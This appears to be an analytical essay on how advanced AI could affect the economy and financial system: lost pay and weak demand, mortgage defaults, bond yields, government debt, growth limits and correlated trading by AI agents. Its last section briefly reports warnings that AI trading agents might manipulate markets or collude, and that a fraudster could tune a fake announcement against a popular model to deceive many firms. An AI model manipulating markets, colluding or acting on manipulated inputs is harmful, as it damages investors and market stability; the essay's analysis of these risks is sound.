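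Evidence of slow change so far is a poor guide to the future, because most of it describes the effects of weaker AI. The payroll records end in June 2026 and the Upwork study in March, before any agent had scored above 17% on the Remote Labor Index. The government hiring records that Meng and Chen analysed in November run only to the end of 2025, so they could not have shown a hiring freeze that began in the summer of 2026.

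## Could lost pay cause a slump and a wave of loan defaults?

When a company replaces staff with AI, it can produce as much as before, but the money it used to pay in wages goes to someone else. Suppose workers lose 100 in pay and would have spent 80 of it. The owners gain 100 in profit and spend 10 of it. Total income hasn't changed, but spending is 70 lower.

The share of one extra unit of income that a household spends is its marginal propensity to consume. Here it is 0.8 for workers and 0.1 for owners, so

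change in spending = 100 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −70.

Shops and other businesses then lose 70 in sales, which lowers the incomes of their workers and owners. If half of each further loss falls on workers and half on owners, people cut their spending by 45 for every 100 of income they lose. The losses add up to 70 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 127. The real total would be smaller, because taxes fall and benefits rise when people lose income, and because some of the lost sales would have been of imports. But output can fall this way even though the economy is able to produce more than before.

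The owners save the 90 they don't spend, and the workers save 20 less than they used to, so total saving rises by 70. If a company borrows that 70 to put up a building, total spending returns to its earlier level. Automation therefore causes a slump only if nothing turns the extra saving back into spending.

### What could fill the gap

The table takes four possible offsets one at a time. The assumptions are illustrative.

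| Offset | Assumption | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 70 |
| Investment | Companies invest the extra 70, but 60% of it pays for imports | 42 |
| Lower prices | Companies pass half the saved wages on to customers, who spend 70% of that money on other things | 40 |
| Higher share prices | The extra profit adds 2,000 to share prices, and owners spend 1 to 3 cents a year per dollar of new wealth | 60 to 20 |
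| Benefits | The government borrows to replace 40% of the lost pay | 38 |

Investment in data centres is the one offset to lost pay that is already happening, although money spent on imported equipment supports jobs abroad. Companies would also cut this investment if they came to doubt that anyone would buy what the data centres produce.

Lower prices help most when companies compete hard. But a displaced worker still owes the same mortgage payment each month, however cheap software becomes. If prices fell across the whole economy, debts would become harder to repay out of falling incomes.

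The share-price row is based on shareholders spending 1 to 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of wealth, the range economists use for US shareholders. Investors who expect an extra 100 of profit every year might pay 2,000 for it, or 20 times earnings. Shareholders would then spend an extra 20 to 60 a year, compared with 10 in the original example. The top of that range would close most of the gap. But investors have to believe the profits will last, and the effect reverses if share prices fall. Higher share prices and lower product prices are also partly alternatives, because savings that companies pass on to customers don't become profit.

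Central banks can also cut interest rates, which encourages people to buy homes and companies to invest. With enough room to cut, they could in principle make up any shortfall in demand. But Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic policies for AI*, find that central banks may run out of room. In the medium run, weak demand lowers the natural interest rate, which is the rate consistent with full employment. It could fall so far that the central bank would need to cut rates below zero, which is hard because people can hold cash instead.

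Inflation could constrain the central bank sooner. The blog post *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* explains that automation reduces companies' demand for workers, so full employment requires lower real wages (what pay can buy). Suppose companies would employ everyone only if real wages were 3% lower. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices would have to rise by about 3% while pay stayed the same. The central bank would then have to choose between inflation and unemployment. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies and lower taxes on labour, which make workers cheaper to employ without cutting their pay.

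The ECB's November 2026 review describes major central banks raising interest rates because higher energy prices had pushed up inflation. Higher rates leave more room for cuts if demand weakens, but a central bank that is fighting inflation may be slow to make them.

### When does a loss of income become a shortage of demand?

*Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19* (Guerrieri, Lorenzoni, Straub and Werning, 2022) examines the related question of whether closing part of the economy could reduce spending by more than it reduces production. This never happens in a model with only one industry, but it can happen with several, because restaurant workers who lose their pay also stop buying things from businesses that are still open.

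The result holds only if other customers don't simply move their restaurant money to those open businesses. A shortage is more likely if the people who lost their pay can't borrow or claim on insurance. The effect also depends on whether a shock shuts down half the industries or shrinks every industry by half, so displacement that wipes out a few occupations could reduce spending more than a small pay cut for everyone, even if workers lose the same total.

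The result doesn't transfer directly to AI. A restaurant's income disappears when it closes, but a company that automates still earns income for its owners, and the size of the shortage depends on what they do with the money. In both cases, though, losses do harm when they fall on people who have no way to keep up their spending.

*Inefficient Automation*, by Beraja and Zorzi, models an economy in which workers displaced by automation need time to move into new occupations and can't borrow enough against their future pay. The gains from automation arrive over many years, but these workers need money now. Companies don't take that into account when they decide how much to automate, so they automate too much. The model's government would slow automation for the sake of efficiency, even if it didn't care about inequality. This reason to slow automation would disappear if workers could change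 occupation at once or borrow freely, and it doesn't depend on a shortage of demand.

The BIS report for 2026 describes a longer-term danger that it calls a demand bottleneck. It uses a model by Rungcharoenkitkul with two groups of households, workers and capital owners, who spend different shares of their income. AI can take over a growing share of tasks, but companies pay to develop new automation only if they expect enough customers for the products. As automation moves income from workers to owners, the market for those products shrinks. Companies expect this and stop investing. Growth first rises, then falls below its historical trend of 2% a year.

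In another version of the same model, AI improves itself and growth keeps accelerating. This version has the fastest growth, yet workers' share of income falls furthest, towards zero, so a low share isn't enough to stop growth. The outcome depends on how far AI profits and innovation rely on consumer demand, which the BIS says nobody knows yet. If AI companies can earn enough from one another and from wealthy owners, weak consumer demand won't hold back growth.

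The BIS simulations run to 2060, so they describe slow growth over decades rather than a crash. The best-known account of a crash is Citrini's essay, published during the software sell-off of early 2026.

### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday, February 22, 2026. The essay, written as a memo from June 2028, calls itself "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it aims to explore a possibility that had received little attention. Alap Shah proposed the idea and co-wrote the essay.

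1. From early 2026, companies replace office workers with AI agents. Profit margins widen and share prices rise. By October 2026 the S&P 500 is close to 8,000 and the Nasdaq is above 30,000.
2. The displaced workers spend less. Productivity and national output keep rising, but households see little of the income. The essay calls this "Ghost GDP".
3. Companies use AI to cut more costs, and the resulting job losses reduce consumer spending again.
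4. AI agents that shop and pay on people's behalf undermine established businesses in software, finance and real estate.
5. Borrowers default on private credit, and the losses spread to insurers.
6. The loss of white-collar pay leads to a mortgage crisis.
7. In June 2028 unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak of October 2026.

The second, fourth and sixth steps follow the summary in The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026). The figures for shares and unemployment appear in extracts from *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* posted on a forum.

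The end point of Citrini's scenario is severe but has precedents. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009, and the S&P 500 lost more than half its value between 2007 and 2009. US shares fall further in the Bank of England's scenario, where AI disappoints investors. The damage in Citrini's scenario happens because AI works well enough to replace people, who then lose their pay.

Share prices fell after the essay was published, and Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which many listeners took for news. The fall shows that investors were nervous, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is likely.

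### How strong are the replies?

The essay's term "ghost GDP" can describe the early part of its scenario, while investment is booming, but not the slump that follows. GDP counts what people, companies and governments buy, plus exports minus imports. If consumers buy much less and GDP still rises, someone else must be buying more. As long as companies or governments do so, there may be great hardship but no general shortage of demand, and if nobody does, GDP falls.

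Britain in the early nineteenth century is an example of the first case. Output per worker grew while real wages stagnated, and the economic historian Robert Allen called this period Engels' pause. Profits rose as a share of income and helped pay for more investment. The economy kept growing, although workers waited decades for their share of the gains.

Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, objects that the scenario requires the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has, and every force that could counter the damage to fail at the same time. The objection about speed is the weaker of the two, because companies that already use AI can switch to a better model quickly. The worked example supports the other objection, since investment and benefits together would reduce the gap from 70 to 10, even with most of the equipment imported.

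Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, wrote the most widely reported reply. According to Fortune (2026), he used current economic data to dispute the scenario. Such data are good evidence against the claim that mass displacement had begun in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028. Payroll records up to June 2026 support Flight, as they show no job losses across the economy. Events are therefore behind the scenario's timetable, although a delay would not make the later steps impossible.

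Whether weak demand speeds up or slows automation is the hardest question to settle. In Citrini's scenario, weak demand speeds it up, and Linas describes the result as a loop with no natural brake. In the BIS model, weak demand slows automation because companies stop paying for more of it.

A slump could push companies to replace more workers with AI, but it could also halt the development of new AI. Suppose a company can replace a $60,000 employee with an AI agent that costs $20,000. As long as the task still needs doing, the company saves $40,000 a year whether sales are good or bad, and poor sales make it more eager to save. Developing a better AI model costs far more and earns money only if customers buy it later, so a slump would probably stop development before it stopped companies from using the AI they already had. A fast spiral of lost pay, falling sales and further job cuts is therefore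 plausible for a year or two, but not indefinitely.

### Why borrowers default

A wave of defaults could happen without a slump in the whole economy. Even if investment and benefits kept total spending steady, the people who lost their jobs would still owe money, and other people's higher profits wouldn't help them pay it back.

Economists have long disagreed about why people stop paying their mortgages. Some borrowers may choose to stop because they owe more than the home is worth (negative equity). Others can't afford the payments after a setback such as losing a job. Still others may default only when both happen.

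Ganong and Noel used bank account records in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (2023) to separate default through hardship from default by choice. They measured how much borrowers' incomes had fallen before they defaulted. Borrowers whose homes are worth more than they owe have no reason to walk away, because they can sell and keep the difference. Their income losses therefore show what default through hardship looks like. Borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth had lost nearly as much income before defaulting, so few of them could have been defaulting purely by choice.

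Among borrowers with negative equity, Ganong and Noel attributed 70% of defaults to bad events alone, 24% to a bad event combined with negative equity, and only 6% to negative equity alone. These estimates are strong evidence that lost income can cause defaults even when borrowers want to keep their homes. They don't show what share of people who lose their income will default, and most may not.

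Savings and a partner's pay can postpone default for a long time. Suppose a couple takes home $11,000 a month and has a $400,000 mortgage over 30 years at 6% interest, which costs about $2,400 a month. One of them loses a job that brought in $6,000 of that income, leaving $5,000. Even after they cut their other spending to $4,000, they are $1,400 short each month. With $25,000 in savings, they can keep paying for almost 18 months. A lender that looked only at missed payments would see nothing wrong during that time.

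The lender's loss then depends on the price of the home. The next table assumes that the home was worth $500,000 and that selling it costs 6% of the price. It leaves out unpaid interest.

| Fall in house price | Money from the sale | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $470,000 | none |
| 10% | $423,000 | none |
| 25% | $352,500 | $47,500 (12%) |
| 40% | $282,000 | $118,000 (30%) |

If house prices hold up, the couple can sell, repay the loan and move somewhere cheaper. That is painful for them, but the lender loses nothing. Lost income mainly determines whether borrowers can pay, and the lender's loss when they can't depends on house prices.

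If 5% of borrowers defaulted after a 25% fall in house prices, a bank with $10 billion of such mortgages and $800 million of capital would lose about $60 million, which it could easily survive. If 15% defaulted after a 40% fall, it would lose about $440 million, more than half its capital. US house prices fell by roughly a quarter after 2006, so a 40% fall nationwide would be extreme. It is more plausible in a city where one industry employs many of the well-paid residents, because the people who have to sell and their usual buyers would lose their incomes together.

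Banks don't bear all of these losses. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the US government rescued in 2008, guarantee many ordinary mortgages. They can't take on jumbo loans, which are mortgages above a certain size. High earners take out many of these loans, and banks keep a large share of them.

### Why high earners matter

In most recessions, people with low pay and insecure jobs are the most likely to lose work. AI could reverse this by replacing lawyers, analysts and programmers first. They spend a smaller share of any extra income than low-paid workers do, but each has much more pay to lose.

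| | One million workers on $40,000 | One million workers on $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | $40 billion | $150 billion |
| Share of it they would have spent | 90% | 60% |
| Lost spending | $36 billion | $90 billion |

On these assumptions, the loss of a million high-paid jobs reduces spending two and a half times as much. That reduction would still be only about 0.4% of US consumer spending, so a 2% drop would take about five million such job losses.

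Estimates of high earners' share of US consumer spending vary widely. Moody's Analytics calculated in 2025 that the top tenth of households by income accounted for nearly half. The US government's Consumer Expenditure Survey put the share for the whole top fifth at just under 40% in 2023. Surveys tend to miss some of what rich households spend, while Moody's has to infer spending from other data. High earners do a large share of the spending on either measure, but the argument that their lost pay could cause a slump is much weaker if the survey is right.

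Unemployment benefits also protect high earners less, because US states cap the weekly payment. If the cap is $600, someone who earned $3,000 a week gets back a fifth of their pay, while someone who earned $900 and receives $450 gets back half. But high earners usually have more savings, and many own shares. A lawyer who loses a job to AI may have a pension fund that has gained from it. Dividing people into workers who lose and owners who gain therefore exaggerates the fall in spending for some workers.

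High earners also take out larger mortgages, because lenders base the size of a loan on income. Most have excellent credit records. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, borrowers with credit scores of at least 760, out of a maximum of 850, have taken out well over half of new US mortgages since 2020. Lenders became far more careful about whom they lent to after 2008, which makes a repeat of the subprime crisis less likely. But a credit score is based on how someone repaid past debts, so it is little help in judging whether the borrower's occupation will survive.

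Lenders also count on borrowers not all getting into trouble at once. If a lender has 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of defaulting for unrelated reasons, usually about 10 will default, and almost never more than 20. Suppose 300 of them work in an occupation that AI takes over, and a fifth of those 300 default. That group alone accounts for 60 defaults. The lender may not have noticed the danger, because the 300 borrowers worked for different employers in different cities.

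Borrowers who find another job may still struggle to pay their mortgage if the new job pays much less. A monthly payment of $2,400 takes 19% of a $150,000 salary before tax, but 38% of a $75,000 salary. A borrower whose pay falls that far no longer counts as unemployed but may still have to sell the home. Unemployment could therefore start to fall while defaults were still rising.

### What official bodies have modelled

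The Bank of England's July analysis of AI leaves out the labour market, which the Bank says it will consider in further work. In March, the Bank was planning a model of a severe AI shock and considering whether to include the results in its stress tests of banks, according to Bloomberg.

Existing stress tests are somewhat reassuring. MyJoyOnline reports that in 2025 UK banks passed a test in which unemployment doubled, house prices fell sharply and the economy shrank by 5%. The Bank of England says that only a severe shock would bring the burden of debt repayments close to earlier peaks, although some vulnerable, low-income households are more exposed.

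These results are a weaker guide to displacement by AI, because two groups of the same size can owe very different amounts. A million newly unemployed people with mortgages averaging £100,000 would owe £100 billion. If AI instead displaced a million people with mortgages averaging £300,000, the unemployment rate would be the same, but they would owe £300 billion. The losses would also last longer if the displaced workers' old occupations never recovered.

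The Bank of England's exercise on private equity and private credit combines much higher unemployment with high inflation and high interest rates, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests private credit's resilience against severe recession*. Companies that replaced staff with cheap AI might instead face weak sales and falling prices, in which case high interest rates would be the wrong assumption.

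The ECB's November review has a section on how weaker demand for labour and higher energy costs could strain vulnerable households, and a separate study of AI adoption and financial stability. The BIS model covers lost wages and weak demand, but over decades. Testing the danger in Citrini's scenario would require combining mass displacement of well-paid workers with a fall in house prices and losses at banks.

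## What would very fast growth do to interest rates and government debt?

Successful AI could harm lenders through very fast growth as well as through a slump, because most bonds pay amounts fixed in advance. If investors come to expect a much richer future, they want a higher return for lending, and new bonds have to pay more. Old bonds with smaller payments then fall in price, even though the borrowers are as likely as ever to repay.

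### Growth and the real interest rate

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Economists link it to growth by asking what rate would make a household equally willing to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year.

An extra dollar matters less to people who already consume a lot. In the standard model its value is proportional to *C*^(−*γ*), where *C* is consumption and *γ* measures how quickly the value falls as consumption rises. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, an extra dollar next year is worth only e^(−*γg*) times as much as one today. The household is also impatient, which reduces the value further by a factor of e^(−*ρ*). Lending a dollar brings back e^*r* dollars, so the two choices are equally good when

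e^*r* × e^(−*ρ*) × e^(−*γg*) = 1.

Taking logarithms gives

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the rate of impatience and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. If the interest rate were lower than this, people would try to borrow against their future riches, and the rate would rise until enough of them were willing to lend.

The table assumes that *ρ* is 1%.

| *γ* | Real rate with 2% growth | Real rate with 10% growth |
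|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 5% | 21% |

Long-term interest rates depend on the growth that investors expect over a bond's whole life, so they can rise years before growth does. Suppose investors used to expect steady growth of 2% and now expect 2% for five years and 8% for the next five. Expected growth over the decade now averages 5%, so with *γ* at 1, the ten-year rate immediately rises by 3 percentage points.

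### Losses on bonds

A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment at the end of its life. If it pays $100 in ten years and investors want a yield of 4% a year, its price is 100 ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or $67.56. At a yield of 7% the price is 100 ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $50.83, about 25% less. The same rise in yield would reduce the price of a longer bond by a larger percentage.

| Years until payment | Loss when the yield rises from 4% to 7% |
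|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 24.8% |
| 30 | 57.4% |

An investor who holds the ten-year bond until it matures still receives $100, but has given up the chance to earn 7%. The fall in price hurts owners more if they have borrowed or may need to sell early.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and holds 20 in these ten-year bonds. It loses 5, which leaves capital of 3. If the bank plans to keep the bonds, accounting rules let it record them at close to the price it paid, so the loss may not appear in its reported capital until depositors withdraw money and force it to sell. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold after interest rates rose. Its depositors, most of whom held more than the insured limit, rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed within two days.

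The same rise in yields may leave a life insurer better off on paper. If it holds 100 in ten-year bonds and owes payments due in 15 years that are worth 92 today, its bonds fall to about 75 and the value of the payments falls to about 60. Its capital therefore rises from 8 to about 15. But customers may cash in old policies to buy new ones that pay more, and the insurer would then have to sell bonds at the low price.

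Pension funds also owe money far in the future, so higher yields often improve their finances. They can still run out of cash if they have borrowed to buy bonds, because lenders demand more collateral as bond prices fall. In autumn 2022, British pension funds in this position had to sell government bonds quickly, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the fire sale.

The gains go to people who start saving after rates have risen, and to borrowers who fixed a low rate beforehand, such as American homeowners with 30-year mortgages. Their gains don't help a bank that is short of capital.

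### What bond yields imply about AI

If fast growth would raise real interest rates, current rates may show whether investors expect it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) developed this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, which defines transformative AI as technology that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%. Expecting extinction would also raise rates, since people who don't expect to be alive have no reason to save.

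To test the link, they compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, drawn from surveys covering 89 countries. Where possible, they took real rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Elsewhere, they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also deducted an estimate of each government's default risk.

When forecasters expected one more percentage point of growth, real rates were 0.2 to 1 point higher, with an average of 0.53. That average is an estimate of *γ*, and it implies that a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about 4 points to real rates. But growth forecasts explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates, and only about 1% in several tests. So although the evidence supports a link, a small change in yields could easily have other causes.

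The US ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, far below what transformative AI within the decade would imply. In the post that introduced this argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Bond yields can't show which is true, but if markets have been wrong, bondholders could lose a great deal when other investors notice.

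### Objections to the formula

The formula treats everyone as one average household. If AI enriches shareholders while most other people's incomes stagnate, the people who set the price of safe bonds may not expect to become richer. Caleb Maresca's model accounts for such differences. In it, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

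Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when the future might turn out badly. A common version of the formula subtracts ½*γ*² times the variance of growth. With *γ* at 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this lowers the rate by 2 points, while a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would add 16 points. Uncertainty of this kind is therefore unlikely to cancel out the effect of a boom on rates.

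Another objection is that interest rates need not rise if people still have good reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that if AI kept inventing goods worth buying, such as treatments that add years of healthy life, an extra dollar might stay valuable however rich people became, which would give them good reason to keep saving.

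Market reactions to new AI models also fit the simple formula poorly. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bonds before and after 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

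Taken literally, the formula would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a lower risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, including extra saving by the wealthy people who gain from AI, and say their data can't show which is right. All the releases they studied came before the much stronger models of 2026. The study is good evidence that AI news moves bond prices, and it gives reason to doubt that the next big advance must push yields up.

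### The rise in yields since 2022

Yields have nevertheless risen. In July 2026 the US government sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.438%, the highest since 2008, according to 东方财富网's *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026). That is about 0.8 points higher than at the end of 2022. If expected growth explained the whole rise, Chow and colleagues' average estimate of *γ* would imply that investors had raised their forecasts of annual growth by about 1.6 points. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that real rates were within historical norms and that monetary policy had probably caused the rise. He thought these rates were evidence against growth of 10% or more in the near future, but that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expect 5%.

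Yields on ordinary 30-year US government bonds rose from 4.63% in late February to 5.66% on October 5, then fell to 5.30% by November 23, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). The rise between February and October would have cut the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about a quarter. The Federal Reserve described the banking system as sound in November, which is some evidence that banks can bear such losses when they build up over several months.

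Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in US Treasury yields to AI, mostly through its effect on growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They named inflation and government deficits as the main causes. AI companies also compete with governments for investors' money when they borrow. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) linked the rise in real yields to bond sales by both.

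Central banks have mostly attributed higher interest rates to energy prices, inflation and government debt. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested the role of AI more directly in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* They added up the changes in the natural rate of interest, which had risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, in the three days around each AI release. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over those days. News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the rise since 2020 and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it, so most of the rise remains unexplained. The method would miss the effect of investors becoming more optimistic about AI gradually, between releases.

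Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Governor Michael Barr expects it to raise the natural rate, because companies will want to invest more and households that expect higher pay will save less. Chair Kevin Warsh has called AI "structurally disinflationary", meaning that it holds prices down by making production cheaper, which would leave room for lower rates. If Warsh is wrong and the Federal Reserve keeps rates too low, inflation could rise, which would also hurt holders of ordinary bonds.

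### Government debt

Fast growth helps a government in debt because its economy grows while the amount it already owes stays the same. Higher interest rates work against this. The usual measure is debt as a share of GDP, which changes each year according to

new ratio = old ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit,

where the primary deficit is the government's spending, excluding interest, minus its revenue, as a share of GDP. The interest rate is the average real rate on all its debt. The next table starts with debt of 100% of GDP and a primary deficit of 3%.

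| Real interest rate | Growth | Debt after one year (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 103.0 |
| 2% | 10% | 95.7 |
| 11% | 10% | 103.9 |
| 5% | 2% | 105.9 |

If GDP grows at the same rate as consumption per person, the formula for the real interest rate gives

interest rate − growth rate = *ρ* + (*γ* − 1) × *g*.

Faster growth therefore makes the debt easier to carry if *γ* is below 1, and harder if it is above 1. Chow and colleagues' average estimate of 0.53 suggests that faster growth would help governments, but their estimates range up to 1, and many economists use higher values.

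When interest rates rise, a government pays the new rate only on money it borrows afterwards. If growth jumped to 10%, the rate on new debt jumped from 2% to 11%, and a fifth of the remaining old debt fell due each year, the average rate would be only about 8% after five years. Growth would exceed that average throughout the five years, which would help to reduce the debt.

Investors could also demand higher rates years before the growth arrives. If a government with debt of 100% of GDP refinanced at the same pace and paid 3 percentage points more on each new long-term bond, it would be spending an extra 2% of GDP a year on interest after five years. It would still owe the higher interest on those bonds if the growth never came.

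The Bank of England warns that government bonds could fall along with AI shares. It assumes that investors expect AI to help governments carry their debts. Kung, Lustig and Paron write in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (The Two Cents) that the fall in yields after model releases may be a sign of this expectation, because good AI news may make US government debt look safer.

### When taxes on pay shrink first

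AI can increase a country's income and still leave its government short of money, because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, includes an extreme scenario in which, by 2030, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45% and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI.

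Suppose GDP would be 100 without AI, and the government taxes pay at 30% and profits at 15%. Companies may pay little extra tax at first because they can often deduct spending on new equipment. Shareholders usually owe no tax on a gain until they sell.

| | Tax on pay | Tax on profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 18.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| GDP of 132, profits taxed at once | 17.8 | 10.9 | 28.7 |
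| GDP of 132, no extra tax on profits yet | 17.8 | 6.0 | 23.8 |
| GDP still 100, profits taxed at once | 13.5 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| GDP still 100, no extra tax on profits yet | 13.5 | 6.0 | 19.5 |

With fast growth and prompt taxes on profits, revenue rises by a fifth. In the last row, companies replace workers before output grows, and revenue falls by almost a fifth. At the same time, more people need benefits and lost pay reduces consumer spending. A government could raise taxes on profits, but passing the law and collecting the money takes time.

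Lenders might react sooner. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate that long-term real rates rise by about 0.25 percentage points for each additional percentage point of GDP in the projected deficit. If forecasters expected the shortfall of 4.5% of GDP in the last row to persist, rates would rise by a little over 1 percentage point, even though the economy hadn't grown.

### What could hold growth back?

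Growth of 10% or more requires AI to speed up nearly everything the economy does. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the tasks that improve most slowly, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. A company that can design a drug in an afternoon still has to wait for patients to complete the trials.

In a simple version of their production formula, total output is

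*Y* = 1 ÷ (*s* ÷ *A* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *H*),

where *s* is the share of tasks that machines do, *A* is the output of those tasks and *H* is the output of the tasks that people do. At the start, both outputs are 1. If machines do half the tasks and become ten times as productive, total output rises by only 82%. Even if they become infinitely productive, it only doubles. The ceiling is 10 times the original output when machines do 90% of tasks, and 100 times when they do 99%. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so on this formula an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

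Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller model to US data since 1950. They found that machines' productivity at their tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs, and that most productivity growth came from automating more tasks. In their model, if automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, which would hardly affect bond yields. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

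The estimates depend on Jones and Tonetti's bold shortcut of asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks industries had automated in each year. The history of tractors and office computers may also be a poor guide to AI that can learn new tasks by itself. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case.

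The effect on wages depends on how many tasks AI still cannot do. Korinek and Suh modelled a race between automation, which lets machines replace workers, and investment, which gives the remaining workers more to work with. If there are always harder tasks that only people can do, wages can rise forever. If AI can eventually do every task, wages collapse while output keeps growing, and they can start to fall before then if automation outpaces investment. A shortage of something that cannot be produced, such as land, would slow growth and make wages fall further. Governments that rely on taxes on wages would therefore be in the most trouble where AI was most capable.

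In Korinek and Jones's modest scenario for 2030, AI adds 1.6% to GDP, and in their middle scenario it adds 8.3%. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, and pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI. Pay in other jobs is 34% higher, because AI can't yet do physical work. The scenarios have no probabilities attached and leave out disruption in financial markets.

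The two studies Jones helped write give very different growth rates, 2.5% by 2075 and 15% by 2030, because the first extends the historical pace of automation and the second's extreme scenario assumes a much faster one. A short boom is also possible with weak links. If machines did half of all tasks and became almost infinitely productive within five years, output would double, growing by nearly 15% a year before slowing again. If growth then returned to 2%, it would average about 8.5% over ten years. Using Chow and colleagues' estimate of *γ*, the ten-year yield would rise by a little over 3 percentage points if investors foresaw this, enough to cost holders of the ten-year bond a quarter of their money.

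## Could AI agents cause a market crash or a bank run?

Falling prices and bad loans do the most damage when many people try to sell or withdraw their money at once, and AI agents could make that more likely. Firms that use similar models may make the same decision at the same moment. Agents may also react to one another's trades, so that one sale leads to many more. Agents that act for depositors may withdraw money faster than a bank can raise cash.

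Computers have traded shares for decades, mostly by following fixed rules. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) contrasts these fast but rigid programs with newer ones that learn from experience, adapt to market conditions and read text. Cook notes that the newer programs may trade in more similar ways, manipulate markets or collude.

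### Many firms, few models

Model monoculture means that many firms depend on the same few AI models, so they err or act alike. Suppose 100 funds each own $100 million of the same bond, and each fund's model has a 5% chance of misreading an announcement and selling the whole holding. The funds sell $500 million on average however many different models they use, but if they all use the same one, there is a 5% chance that they sell all $10 billion at once.

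| Models in use | Average sales | Chance that sales reach $2 billion | Chance that every fund sells ($10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, one per fund | $500 million | almost none | almost none |
| 5, each used by 20 funds | $500 million | 23% | 3 in 10 million |
| 1 | $500 million | 5% | 5% |

If the market can absorb sales of $2 billion but not $10 billion, using a single model leaves a 1 in 20 chance of a crash, while using five is enough to keep the market safe.

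Funds that share a model may still decide differently, because they own different assets and give the model different instructions. If each fund's decision varies with a standard deviation of *σ*, and any two decisions have a correlation of *ρ*, the average decision of *N* funds has a variance of

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *N*).

If 100 funds are uncorrelated, their average varies a tenth as much as a single fund. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the average varies 55% as much, and increasing the number of funds to 1,000 makes almost no difference.

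In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a more general version of this result. They show that a shared model creates a minimum level of risk that remains however many agents use it. Their work is theoretical. They describe their numbers as illustrative and call fitting their models to real data the central open problem. The work gives good reason to ask how many firms depend on each AI model, but it can't show how close markets are to danger.

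Fed governor Michael Barr made the same argument without the mathematics at a conference in Milan on November 16. In the speech, Barr (2026), *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, he warned that traders may rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. According to EconoTimes, Barr said that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more broadly. For example, a fraudster could test a fake announcement on a popular model until it was convincing, and it would then probably deceive many firms that use that model.

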